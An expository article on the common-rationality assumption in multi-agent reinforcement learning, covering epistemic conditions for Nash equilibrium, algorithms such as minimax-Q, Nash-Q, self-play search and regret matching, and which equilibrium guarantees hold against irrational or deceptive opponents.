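# The common-rationality assumption in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what happens when players are not rational

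## Rationality, common knowledge and equilibrium

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains several decision-makers in a shared environment. Each tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Because each player's reward also depends on what the others do, a method that computes good behaviour for one player must assume something about the rest. Many methods take their assumption from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another. They assume that all players are rational, that all know that all are rational, that all know that all know it, and so on without end. This is the common-rationality assumption. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of misinformation attacks, attributes it to every standard multi-agent learning algorithm and shows how an attacker can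 exploit it.

The common-rationality assumption predates multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithms, and economists and philosophers have spent decades working out what it implies. It implies less than people often suppose and does not, on its own, guarantee that the players reach an equilibrium.

### Games, policies and best responses

Ordinary reinforcement learning deals with a single learner. It treats any other agent as part of the environment, and so assumes that agent's behaviour is fixed. In 1994, Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* dropped that restriction by using a model that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had published in 1953.

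A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward function for each player and a transition rule. At every step all players choose at the same moment. Their joint choice, together with the current state, decides what each of them earns and how likely each possible next state is. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. If play lasts $H$ steps, the value of a set of policies to player $i$ is that player's expected total reward,

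$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_{i,h}(s_h, a_h)\right],$$

where $s_h$ is the state at step $h$ and $a_h$ the list of actions that the players take there.

A Markov game with one state and one step is a one-shot game, and its policies are called strategies. A pure strategy picks one action with certainty, while a mixed strategy randomises over actions. The table below shows a two-player one-shot game from McMahan and colleagues. The row player chooses U or D, the column player chooses L or R, and each cell lists the row player's reward first.

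| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

An attacker seeks to profit from another player's error, and the victim is the player who makes the error. Here the row player is the victim and the column player is the attacker.

A best response is a policy that earns the most possible against given policies of the other players. The victim's best response to L is D, and its best response to R is U. The attacker's best response to U is L. Both L and R are best responses to D, because the attacker earns nothing either way. L is therefore a dominant strategy for the attacker, meaning one that is best whatever the victim does. One strategy *strictly* dominates another if it earns more against every possible choice of the other players. L does not strictly dominate R, because the two earn the same against D.

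A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others. The pair (D, L) is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by switching alone. McMahan and colleagues call it the game's unique equilibrium, but it is unique only among pure strategies. D also forms an equilibrium with any mixed strategy that plays L with probability at least 1/2. The attacker earns 0 in all of these equilibria.

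Playing D is sensible only for a victim who expects L. Should the attacker play R after all, D earns nothing. A victim who wants to depend on no expectation at all can toss a fair coin between U and D, which earns ½ on average against either column. This is the victim's security strategy (or maximin strategy), the strategy with the highest guaranteed expected reward whatever the others do. If $A$ is the table of the victim's rewards, $x$ the victim's mixed strategy and $y$ the attacker's, it solves

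$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top A\, y .$$

The table describes a general-sum game, in which the players' rewards can add up to anything. In a zero-sum game they always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If the attacker's rewards were the victim's with the sign reversed, the only equilibrium would have both players tossing fair coins, and the victim's equilibrium strategy would be its security strategy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that equilibrium strategies and security strategies are the same in every finite two-player zero-sum game, and the expected reward they secure is the value of the game. In general-sum games the two can differ, as they do in the table, and an equilibrium strategy may guarantee its player very little.

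These ideas also apply to Markov games. One can treat a Markov game as a very large payoff table whose rows and columns are entire policies, but researchers usually look for a Markov perfect equilibrium, a set of policies that is in equilibrium starting from any state at any step.

### What each level of knowledge rules out

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, call a player rational if the player's action maximises expected reward given the player's beliefs. The definition places no requirements on those beliefs, so a player who is badly mistaken about an opponent is still rational if the action is the best one given the mistaken beliefs. It applies to both people and programs, since a belief here is only a set of probabilities over what the other players will do.

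A fact is mutual knowledge if every player knows it. It is common knowledge if every player also knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. Aumann and Brandenburger use "know" to mean "assign probability 1 to", which is weaker than the everyday meaning because a player can be certain of something false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) has a game that shows what the levels do. Ann picks a row, Bob picks a column, and Ann's reward is listed first.

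| | c | l | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| y | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| z | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

First assume only that Ann and Bob are both rational. Column l gives Bob a higher payoff than r in every row, so he never plays r. Ann could still play any row, even z, which is her best response if she thinks Bob is likely enough to play r.

If Ann also knows that Bob is rational, she can rule out r. Without r, x gives her a payoff of 3 or 1, depending on Bob's choice, while z gives her 0 either way, so she rules out z too. If Bob knows all this about Ann, he can also rule out z. That leaves x and y for Ann and l and c for Bob. None of these strategies strictly dominates another, so further levels of knowledge change nothing.

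Game theorists call this procedure the iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. It can take more steps, as in a game from Bonanno's (2012) *Epistemic foundations of game theory* where each player has four strategies and four of the eight are eliminated one after another. Each elimination requires one more level of "knows that" than the last. A strategy can also be strictly dominated by a mixture of other strategies even when no single strategy dominates it.

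Common certainty of rationality yields exactly the strategies that survive this elimination. Bonanno proves both directions for a simple case in which players rank outcomes without attaching probabilities. Suppose that common certainty of rationality holds and that everyone's choices have survived the first several rounds. If the next round eliminated some player's choice, that player would have an alternative that does better against everything the player thinks possible, and so would not be rational. Therefore no round eliminates any player's choice. Conversely, suppose the players choose any combination of surviving strategies, and each is certain only of their own choice and that everyone's choice is a survivor. Then all the players are rational, and they have common certainty of this.

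Surviving outcomes need not be equilibria. Four outcomes survive in the game of Ann and Bob, but only (x, l) and (y, c) are Nash equilibria. Suppose Ann expects l and plays x, while Bob expects y and plays c. The outcome is (x, c), and they earn 1 each, although either could have earned 3 by switching alone. Both are rational, and each thinks the other is too. Ann can defend her expectation because Bob would play l if he expected x, and he would expect x if he thought she expected l. Bob can defend his by the same reasoning about y and c. Both lines of reasoning are consistent with common knowledge of rationality at every level, but Ann's leads her to expect (x, l) and Bob's leads him to expect (y, c).

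Bonanno's game is starker. The four outcomes left at the end of it are these:

| | e | f |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |
| B | 5, 4 | 6, 3 |

In every cell, one player would prefer to have switched actions. If the numbers are rewards, the only equilibrium is mixed: one player plays A half the time and the other plays e two thirds of the time. Common knowledge of rationality permits all four cells and does not determine those proportions.

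Elimination lets a player justify each surviving action with a different belief about the opponent, whereas equilibrium requires a single belief that justifies every action the player might take (Brandl and Brandt, 2026, *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*).

### When beliefs add up to an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger identify conditions that lead to a Nash equilibrium, starting with an easy case. If every player is rational, knows their own rewards and knows what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium more or less by definition. The players don't need to know whether the others are rational.

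Usually, though, players do not know each other's choices. They have conjectures, which are probability distributions over what the others will do. With two players, Ann's conjecture about Bob has the form of a mixed strategy for Bob, and his about her has the form of a mixed strategy for Ann. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for two players has three premises:

- both players know both reward functions;
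- both know that both are rational;
- both know both conjectures.

The two conjectures, read as mixed strategies, therefore form a Nash equilibrium. The argument requires only mutual knowledge throughout, not infinitely many levels of knowledge about what the other player knows.

The proof starts with any action of Ann's that Bob thinks possible. Bob knows that Ann is rational, knows her rewards and knows her conjecture, so the action must be a best response to her conjecture. The same holds for any action of Bob's that Ann thinks possible. Each conjecture therefore contains only best responses to the other. The mishap at (x, c) cannot occur under these premises, because if Bob knew that Ann expected l, he would also know that she would not play y. The conjectures are in equilibrium, but the moves need not be. In matching pennies, each player may think the other equally likely to show heads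 or tails, but whichever sides they show, one of them would have done better by showing the other side.

The premise about rewards is easy to overlook because the word "rational" can seem to include it. If Ann knows that Bob is rational, she knows that he will choose well according to his own preferences. Unless she also knows what he gains from each outcome, she cannot eliminate r, and the chain of eliminations never starts. Aumann and Brandenburger state that it is not enough for each player to know their own rewards, or for players to be rational without this being known. Bonanno also considers knowing an opponent's preferences a much more demanding assumption than knowing one's own, particularly when those preferences include attitudes to risk.

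With three or more players, the conditions are stronger. The players must have a common prior, so their probabilities differ only because their information differs. They must again know all the reward functions and know that all players are rational. Their conjectures must be common knowledge, and finitely many levels of knowledge are not enough. Then all players who have a conjecture about a given player have the same one, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

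One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows that, without a common prior, rational players can fail to reach an equilibrium. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails, and Rowena wins if they match. A third player, Matt, can take a certain payoff of 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if he is right and nothing if he is wrong. In equilibrium, Rowena and Colin randomise evenly and independently, so the bet is worth 1½ and Matt takes the 2. But if Matt believes that their choices are correlated and match three times in four, the bet is worth 2¼ to him and he takes it. Everyone is rational, and their rationality, the game and the conjectures are all common knowledge. All three players also agree that Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show heads or tails. The result is still not an equilibrium, because the others do not share Matt's belief that the two choices are correlated.

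These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by chance while knowing very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, contrary to a common misconception, common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium play. However, Polak (1997), in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality*, showed that Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions imply common knowledge of rationality in games of complete information, where all players know the rewards. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) reports that later authors have managed with somewhat weaker common-knowledge assumptions.

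It is harder to explain how players would come to know each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, but they say they do not want to make too much of it. For larger groups there may be no general answer. *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games* (Ismail, 2022) proves that mutual knowledge of rationality and mutual knowledge of correct beliefs can contradict each other, although they are compatible in two-player zero-sum games.

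Brandl and Brandt have a result for two-player zero-sum games that does not require either player to know that the opponent is rational. They suppose that each player has a set of plausible actions in the game and in every smaller game obtained by removing actions. They then impose two conditions. A single belief about the opponent must make all of a player's plausible actions best responses, and plausible actions must stay plausible when implausible ones are removed. For almost every two-player zero-sum game, exactly one assignment of plausible actions satisfies both conditions, and it consists of the actions that the equilibrium uses with positive probability.

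This does not fully justify equilibrium play, because it determines which actions a player may use but not how often to use each. Outside zero-sum games, there may be several such assignments, or none. The argument also still requires an assumption about the other player, though a milder one. The players must share an understanding of how plausibility behaves, and Brandl and Brandt show that their second condition can replace common knowledge of rationality in deriving the results of elimination.

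### Three ways for the assumption to fail

When an attacker profits, or tries to, it helps to identify which premise was false and who was relying on it. Three different failures are all called irrationality, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others. The table of victim and attacker can illustrate the three failures.

A perfectly rational victim may be wrong about the attacker's rewards. Say the attacker spreads a false report that R gives it the higher reward. The victim trusts the report, reasons that a rational attacker will play R, and responds with U. The attacker then plays L and gets 5 instead of 0, while the victim gets 0 instead of 1. Both players are rational, and the victim correctly believes that the attacker is. But the victim lacks knowledge of the attacker's rewards, which Aumann and Brandenburger list as a separate premise. The attack works because the victim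 reasons faithfully from the other premises.

A victim can also play badly without holding any false beliefs. For example, a trained policy that should respond to L with D might play U three times in ten, perhaps because training stopped too soon. An attacker who plays L then earns 1½ on average without lying. In two-player zero-sum games, researchers measure this weakness as exploitability, which is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent earns against a policy. In the zero-sum version of the table, an attacker who switches to R holds the same policy to 0.3, while choosing between U and D with a fair coin would have secured 0.5, so the policy's exploitability is 0.2.

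Attackers can also err by overestimating the victim's rationality. The false report about R gains the attacker nothing if the victim never reads reports and plays D out of habit. Overestimating an opponent can make a player miss an available reward. Ann, certain that Bob is rational, rules out r and then z. If Bob plays r anyway, she gets 0 or 1, when z would have given her 4. In a game with several moves, she would also have to decide what to infer from Bob's mistake about his next move. An attacker takes the same risk when trying to steer a no-regret learner, one whose average reward approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. The plan's success depends on how accurately the attacker has guessed how the victim learns.

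## Where learning algorithms assume rational opponents

The victim in the table could either forecast the attacker's move or act without a forecast. The designer of a multi-agent learning algorithm has the same choice at every state of a Markov game. In the oldest family of methods, one line of the update rule determines whether the algorithm forecasts the opponent's move.

That family descends from Q-learning, a method for a lone learner. The learner keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, which estimates the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the action brings a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the learner corrects the estimate a little:

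$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,], \qquad V(s') = \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Taking the maximum makes sense for a lone learner because it picks the next action itself. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, traced what happened when researchers applied this rule to Markov games. The crudest extension gives each player an ordinary Q-learner and leaves the other players' actions out of its Q-table. Such an independent learner assumes nothing about anyone's rationality, but it does assume that the others' behaviour stays fixed, which is false when they are learning too.

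A better table has an entry for every combination of actions, $Q(s,a_1,a_2)$. But player 1 chooses only $a_1$, so it can no longer estimate $V(s')$ by taking the maximum. Most of the rules that researchers have used instead assume something about how player 2 will behave.

### Minimax-Q and the worst case

Littman proposed a rule for two-player zero-sum games that avoids making such a claim. In minimax-Q, the value of a state is the most that player 1 can secure there:

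$$V_1(s) \leftarrow \max_{x} \; \min_{a_2} \; \sum_{a_1} x(a_1)\, Q_1(s,a_1,a_2),$$

where $x$ ranges over the mixed strategies of player 1. This is the security strategy again, with Q-values in place of rewards, and the learner finds it by solving a small linear program at each update. If the last step of a game were the victim's half of the table, the victim would record a value of ½ and toss a coin.

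This formula includes the opponent's actions but not its rewards or beliefs. The guarantee holds even if the opponent blunders, because a blunder leaves player 1 with at least the guaranteed amount. It therefore doesn't require a rational opponent, although the minimum can be read as a forecast that a rational enemy will do the most damage it can.

The guarantee depends on the learner having seen enough of the game. Littman could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges. He and Csaba Szepesvári later proved that it does if the learner keeps trying every combination of actions in every state. Littman concedes in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that an uncooperative training opponent can prevent this by confining play to a small part of the state space, and the resulting policy may then be very poor everywhere else.

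Littman's experiment shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of worst-case reasoning. Two players compete for a ball on a four-by-five grid. They choose moves simultaneously, the moves take effect in random order, and a player who runs into the other loses the ball. A clever defender can block any predictable attack forever, so a good policy has to randomise. Littman trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, for a million steps each, and froze them. Each then played against a hand-built player and a "challenger", a new Q-learner that had trained against that policy alone.

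| Learning rule | Training opponent | Games won against the hand-built player | Games won against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | random player | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | another minimax-Q learner | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | random player | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | another Q-learner | 76.3% | 0% |

The Q-learner in the bottom row looks like the best of the four in every column except the last. Littman attributed its record against the hand-built player to luck, since its defence happened to suit that opponent perfectly. Neither Q-learner scored against its challenger, because Q-learning produces deterministic policies. The minimax policies should have broken even against their challengers, and their shortfall suggests that a million steps were too few.

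Caution also made games take longer. All four policies won more than 99% of their games against a player who moved at random, but the Q-learner trained against that opponent finished 11,300 games in 100,000 steps, while its minimax counterpart finished only 6,500.

In a general-sum game, Player 1 can still run minimax-Q on its own rewards and keep the worst-case guarantee. But it can give up much more reward than in a zero-sum game, because it guards against harm that the other player may have no reason to cause.

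### Nash-Q and the shared equilibrium

For general-sum games, Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, replaced the worst case with an equilibrium:

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\,[\,r_i + \gamma\, \mathrm{Nash}_i(Q_1(s'),\dots,Q_n(s'))\,],$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ lists the actions of all $n$ players. A player who uses this rule keeps a Q-table for everyone, and so has to observe everyone's rewards. On reaching $s'$, it treats the current Q-values there as the payoff tables of a one-shot game, called the stage game. It computes a Nash equilibrium of the stage game and credits each player with the payoff at that equilibrium.

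The update's calculation relies on the common-rationality assumption. It makes sense if the other players maximise their own rewards, the learner knows those rewards, and all players settle on the same equilibrium at $s'$ and at every later state. The last condition requires more than common knowledge of rationality, since Ann and Bob had that and still ended up at (x, c).

In the table of victim and attacker, the victim could record any value between ½ and 1 for that state, depending on which equilibrium it computes. If two players pick different equilibria, their Q-tables diverge, and the error spreads to earlier states.

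Hu and Wellman's convergence proof rules this out by assumption. According to Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), the proof covers two cases. Either every stage game met during learning has a joint action that gives all players their highest payoff, or every one has a saddle point, an equilibrium where no player loses if another deviates. The victim and attacker's game has neither. Shoham and colleagues thought a game was extremely unlikely to meet these conditions throughout learning, and that it would be hard to check beforehand whether it did.

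Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two grid games whose stage games violated the conditions of the convergence proof. Learning still always converged in the first game, which has a single set of equilibrium Q-values. In the second, which has three, it converged in 68 to 90% of trials, according to Rawat. Both players also did better when at least one of them used Nash-Q than when both used single-agent Q-learning, so a false assumption about the other player need not be harmful.

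Shoham and colleagues objected to the principle of relying on equilibria. A player can follow a maximin strategy alone, but an equilibrium strategy is good advice only if the other players follow their parts of the same equilibrium. When there are several equilibria, the players need something to coordinate them, which Shoham and colleagues called an oracle, and it is then unclear what learning contributes. Two algorithms related to Nash-Q do not resolve this difficulty. Correlated-Q learning uses correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player, but the players must still agree on which equilibrium to use. Friend-or-Foe Q-learning applies the minimax rule to enemies and, for friends, takes the maximum over both players' actions, which assumes that the friend will pick the matching action.

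*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2023 descendant of Nash-Q for large state spaces that still has this difficulty. The algorithm solves for an equilibrium at every stage game in every episode. With so many states, the Q-values are only approximate, and an arbitrarily small error in them can make the algorithm choose a quite different equilibrium.

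### The opponent inside a self-play search

No table could hold every position in chess or Go. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) train a neural network by self-play, on games against itself, and combine it with a tree search that looks ahead from the current position. The network provides two things for each position $s$: a probability $P(s,a)$ for each move and an estimate of who is winning. The search then runs many simulated lines of play, choosing at each position the move with the highest score

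$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is now the average result of the lines that went through the move, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried.

On the opponent's turns in a simulated line, the search uses the same formula and network with the sign of the result reversed, so the agent models its opponent as a copy of itself. Suppose the network gives a strong opponent reply a probability of 0.001. After 1,600 visits to that position, with $c = 1$, the bonus for the untried reply is $0.001 \times 40 = 0.04$, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If the reply's starting estimate is more than 0.04 below the score of the opponent's apparent best move, the search still has not tried it.

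With unlimited visits, the exploration bonus would eventually make the search try every move, and the result would approach minimax play. On a realistic budget, the search comes closer to assuming that the opponent will overlook the same moves as the agent. This is a stranger assumption than rationality, because a rational opponent would play a strong reply even if the agent had overlooked it. Attackers have learned to find these blind spots, and training doesn't reliably remove them, because self-play games seldom reach positions that neither copy of the agent steers towards.

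### Learning from regret

Regret-minimising methods start from a player's own record. In regret matching, a player calculates for each action how much more it would have earned by playing that action in every past round, given what the opponents actually did. It then picks among the actions with positive regret, with probability proportional to their regret. If the victim has played U for ten rounds and the attacker has played L each time, the victim has earned nothing, while D would have earned 10. The regret is therefore 10 for D and 0 for U, so the victim switches to D.

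This calculation does not use the attacker's reason for playing L, so the long-run guarantee about the victim's average reward is the same whether the attacker is rational, malicious or broken.

For games with hidden cards, counterfactual regret minimisation keeps a separate tally of regret for every situation that a player can distinguish. The designer normally runs it for both sides at once, so it also trains against a copy of itself. But in a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies played approaches an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy in such a game is also a security strategy. Its guarantee therefore holds even if the opponent doesn't resemble the copy. Rawat describes the best-known product of this method, the 2015 program Cepheus, which essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em. A perfect adversary could win less than a thousandth of a big blind per game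 from it.

### Teams that train together

In a cooperative team, all players receive the same reward, and one designer usually trains all their policies together. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, point out that equilibrium analysis is of little use here because the agents are not free to deviate from the procedure they were given. Each policy can rely on its partners to do exactly what they did in training.

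A small game in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) shows how specific that reliance is. Two players each choose 0 or 1, and each earns 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. One team may learn that the first player chooses 0 and the second chooses 1, while another team learns the reverse, and both teams play perfectly. If the first player of one team then plays with the second player of the other, they choose the same action every time and earn nothing, although both are still rational, as Ann and Bob were at (x, c).

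The table compares the methods.

| Method | Assumption about the other players | Guarantee | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | Their behaviour stays fixed | A best response, if it does | Any |
| Minimax-Q | None about how they choose | At least the value of the game, after convergence | Two-player zero-sum |
| Nash-Q | They play the same equilibrium of every stage game | Equilibrium values, under restrictive conditions | General-sum |
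| Self-play with tree search | They choose moves much as the agent would | None on a finite search budget | Mostly two-player zero-sum |
| Regret matching | None | Average reward close to that of the best fixed action | Repeated games |
| Joint team training | They follow the policies that trained alongside | None with other partners | Common reward |

### Do all standard algorithms assume common rationality?

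McMahan and colleagues attribute the common-rationality assumption to every standard algorithm. As they describe it, the victim forms a game from its own rewards and the attacker's reported rewards, and expects the attacker to play its part in some solution of that game. Nash-Q fits this description closely. Minimax-Q and regret matching do not, because their updates never use the attacker's reported rewards, so a false report of those rewards cannot affect them.

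Some newer learning algorithms also don't assume rational opponents. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), a review of simple learning dynamics, covers players who respond to each other's current strategies without coordinating and still converge in zero-sum games. D'Andrea and Light analyse two ordinary designs for general-sum games. In the first, an actor-critic method, each player sees the state, everyone's actions and its own reward, but not the others' policies, rewards or learning rules. In the second, a policy-gradient method, a player doesn't see the others' actions either. If all players learn in this way, their play approaches a weak kind of equilibrium, in which nobody gains by fixing on a different action in the current state. The proof requires players to learn in a particular way, but they don't need any beliefs about each other's rationality.

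The claim is more accurate when the same algorithms are used to solve games. Shoham and colleagues distinguish learning as a way to act from learning as a way to compute, where one person runs the algorithm for all players to find a solution. A victim who solves the reported game this way, and then responds to the attacker's half of the solution, has predicted a rational attacker, even if the solver was a regret-minimising one. Regret minimisation leads to coarse correlated equilibria, though, which can include strictly dominated actions. This does not affect the attack that McMahan and colleagues build, because they use false rewards that make one of the attacker's actions dominant.

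So only some ways of using an algorithm rely on the assumption, and a player can avoid them, but an attacker can still gain. If the victim in the table ignores all reports and tosses its coin, it secures its ½, but an attacker who knows this plays L and gets 2½ on average, compared with 0 in equilibrium.

### A second meaning of "rational"

Much of the literature on learning in games uses "rational" in a different sense. In 2001 Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two tests for a learning algorithm. An algorithm is rational if it converges to a best response whenever the other players settle on stationary policies (policies that no longer change). It is convergent if it settles on a stationary policy when all players use it. If all players use the same algorithm and it passes both tests, they end up in a Nash equilibrium.

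This kind of rationality tests whether a learner can take advantage of an opponent who isn't rational. Against someone who always plays rock, a minimax-Q player keeps mixing rock, paper and scissors evenly and only breaks even, so minimax-Q fails the test. Independent Q-learning passes because it learns to play paper, but it may never settle on a strategy against a copy of itself. *AWESOME*, a 2003 paper named after its algorithm, treats passing this test and settling on a strategy in self-play as the minimum that any multi-agent learner should satisfy, and presents an algorithm for repeated games that does both. Rawat finds no algorithm that does both for Markov games in general.

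*Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) uses another definition of rationality, under which an algorithm is rational if adopting it is close to an equilibrium, so that no player could gain much by dropping it while the others kept it. Regret matching and fictitious play, in which a player best-responds to how often the opponent has played each action, can both fail this condition by an unlimited factor. An example from Shoham and colleagues suggests why. A row player has a dominant action that earns 2 per round once the column player has learned to respond to it. If the row player keeps playing its other action instead, the column player can learn a different response that earns the row player 3 per round.

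### Desiderata that pull against each other

Rawat credits Shoham, Powers and Grenager, in the version of their article published in 2007, with five desiderata for multi-agent learning:

- convergence to a stationary strategy in self-play;
- rationality in Bowling and Veloso's sense;
- reaching an equilibrium;
- safety, which Rawat defines as a guarantee of at least the Nash value;
- social welfare.

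The February 2006 text of the article has no such list. It lists five research agendas instead: computing solutions, describing how people learn, finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, controlling cooperative teams, and earning high rewards against other self-interested players. The article criticizes researchers for mixing these up, and it does not treat convergence to equilibrium as a goal in itself when the aim is high reward. It also discusses several sets of criteria, including its own, and the items on Rawat's list resemble a blend of these.

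The five criteria are hard to satisfy together. Safety and rationality conflict whenever the opponent is weak, since a player who switches to paper to exploit an opponent's rock can lose to scissors. Shoham and colleagues note that equilibrium players never win rock-paper-scissors tournaments. Social welfare conflicts with low regret. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player always earns more by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, a no-regret learner has to defect, because regret is calculated without considering how the learner's actions affect what the other player does next.

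Safety as Rawat states it is sometimes impossible to achieve. In the table, the victim earns 1 at the equilibrium (D, L), but no strategy guarantees it more than ½. Shoham and colleagues require only that a player get its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other players do, which is always possible.

Powers and Shoham's own criteria reduce the conflict by limiting what counts as success. The designer names a class of target opponents, and the algorithm must earn nearly the maximum against those, nearly the security level against everyone else, and a good reward against copies of itself. They proved that one algorithm meets all three requirements in two-player repeated games when the targets are stationary opponents. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most algorithms of this sort follow a pattern they call "propose,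 then adapt." The player first offers a solution that a copy of itself would accept, such as a particular equilibrium, and adapts if the opponent does not accept it. They found almost no guarantees on how well copies do together within a finite time, and the few algorithms with such guarantees had no proof of earning high rewards against even simple opponents that were not copies.

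## Which equilibrium guarantees survive an irrational opponent

A learner that has reached an equilibrium knows what it will earn if the other players do their part, but they may not. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that an account of rational play had to allow for this. They thought that a set of rules that is optimal for each participant only as long as the rest conform would be a questionable solution if some participants could gain by breaking the rules, and especially if the conformists lost by it. They wanted the amount that a rational player "can get" to be a minimum, which the player would exceed if the others made mistakes. Two-player zero-sum games meet that standard, but most other games do not.

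### Two-player zero-sum games

Let $u(x,y)$ be player 1's expected reward when player 1 uses strategy $x$ and player 2 uses strategy $y$, so that player 2 expects $-u(x,y)$. The minimax theorem is the equation

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y) \;=\; v .$$

On the left, player 1 commits to a mixed strategy and player 2 then picks the reply that is worst for player 1. On the right, player 2 commits and player 1 replies. When both players can randomise, player 1 gets the value $v$ either way, even though replying might seem better than committing.

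Suppose that $(x^*,y^*)$ is an equilibrium. Because $x^*$ is a best response to $y^*$, player 1 earns $\max_x u(x,y^*)$, which is at least $v$. Because $y^*$ is a best response to $x^*$, and player 2 gains whatever player 1 loses, player 1 also earns $\min_y u(x^*,y)$, which is at most $v$. This reward must therefore be exactly $v$, and it is the least that player 1 can earn by playing $x^*$ against any opponent.

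The proof depends on player 2 gaining whatever player 1 loses. An equilibrium opponent already does as much damage as it can, so an opponent who plays differently, whether from confusion, spite or a software fault, leaves player 1 no worse off. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows $x^*$ in advance, as long as it cannot predict the random draws.

The guarantee holds on average over many games, and $v$ may be negative if the rules favour the other side. Brown and Sandholm (2019) therefore call an equilibrium strategy unbeatable only if neither side has a built-in advantage or the players alternate seats.

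Learning algorithms usually stop before they reach an exact equilibrium. Suppose that training ends with a pair $(\hat x,\hat y)$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the total deviation gain, which is what player 1 could gain by switching to a best response plus what player 2 could gain by doing the same:

$$\varepsilon = \big[\max_x u(x,\hat y) - u(\hat x,\hat y)\big] + \big[u(\hat x,\hat y) - \min_y u(\hat x,y)\big] = \max_x u(x,\hat y) - \min_y u(\hat x,y).$$

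Since $\max_x u(x,\hat y)$ is at least $v$, $\min_y u(\hat x,y)$ is at least $v-\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, each player's strategy in the pair therefore guarantees that player nearly the value of the game against any opponent. The gap $\varepsilon$ equals the sum of the two players' exploitabilities.

In the zero-sum version of the victim's table, the value is 0.5. Suppose the victim plays U three times in ten and the attacker plays L six times in ten. The victim earns 0.54 and could earn 0.6 by always playing D. The attacker could hold the victim to 0.3 by always playing R. The total deviation gain is 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.3, so the victim is guaranteed at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The victim's true worst case is 0.3, which is higher than this bound because part of the total gain comes from the imbalance in the attacker's strategy.

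This bound is convenient because researchers can calculate $\varepsilon$ without knowing $v$. But the calculation requires an exact best response, which nobody can compute in a game as large as Go. If researchers train a challenger to approximate one, a weak challenger will lead them to underestimate $\varepsilon$ and overestimate the guarantee.

The guarantee also applies only to the game that the player has solved, so a strategy that is unbeatable in a simplified game can lose in the real one. Pluribus, for example, planned with between one and fourteen bet sizes at each decision, although its opponents could bet any whole number of dollars from 100 to 10,000.

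### What the guarantee gives up

In rock-paper-scissors, uniform random play is safe but only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing paper would win 1 per round against that opponent, but it isn't safe because, as Brown and Sandholm point out, the opponent could change strategies at any moment.

A player can also exploit constant rock only partly, by playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds of the time. This earns ⅔ per round against constant rock and never loses more than ⅓ per round on average. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) calls a strategy $\varepsilon$-safe if it falls short of the game's value by at most $\varepsilon$ in the worst case. Always playing paper would raise both the gain and the worst-case loss to 1, so the last third of the gain adds twice as much risk as the first two thirds.

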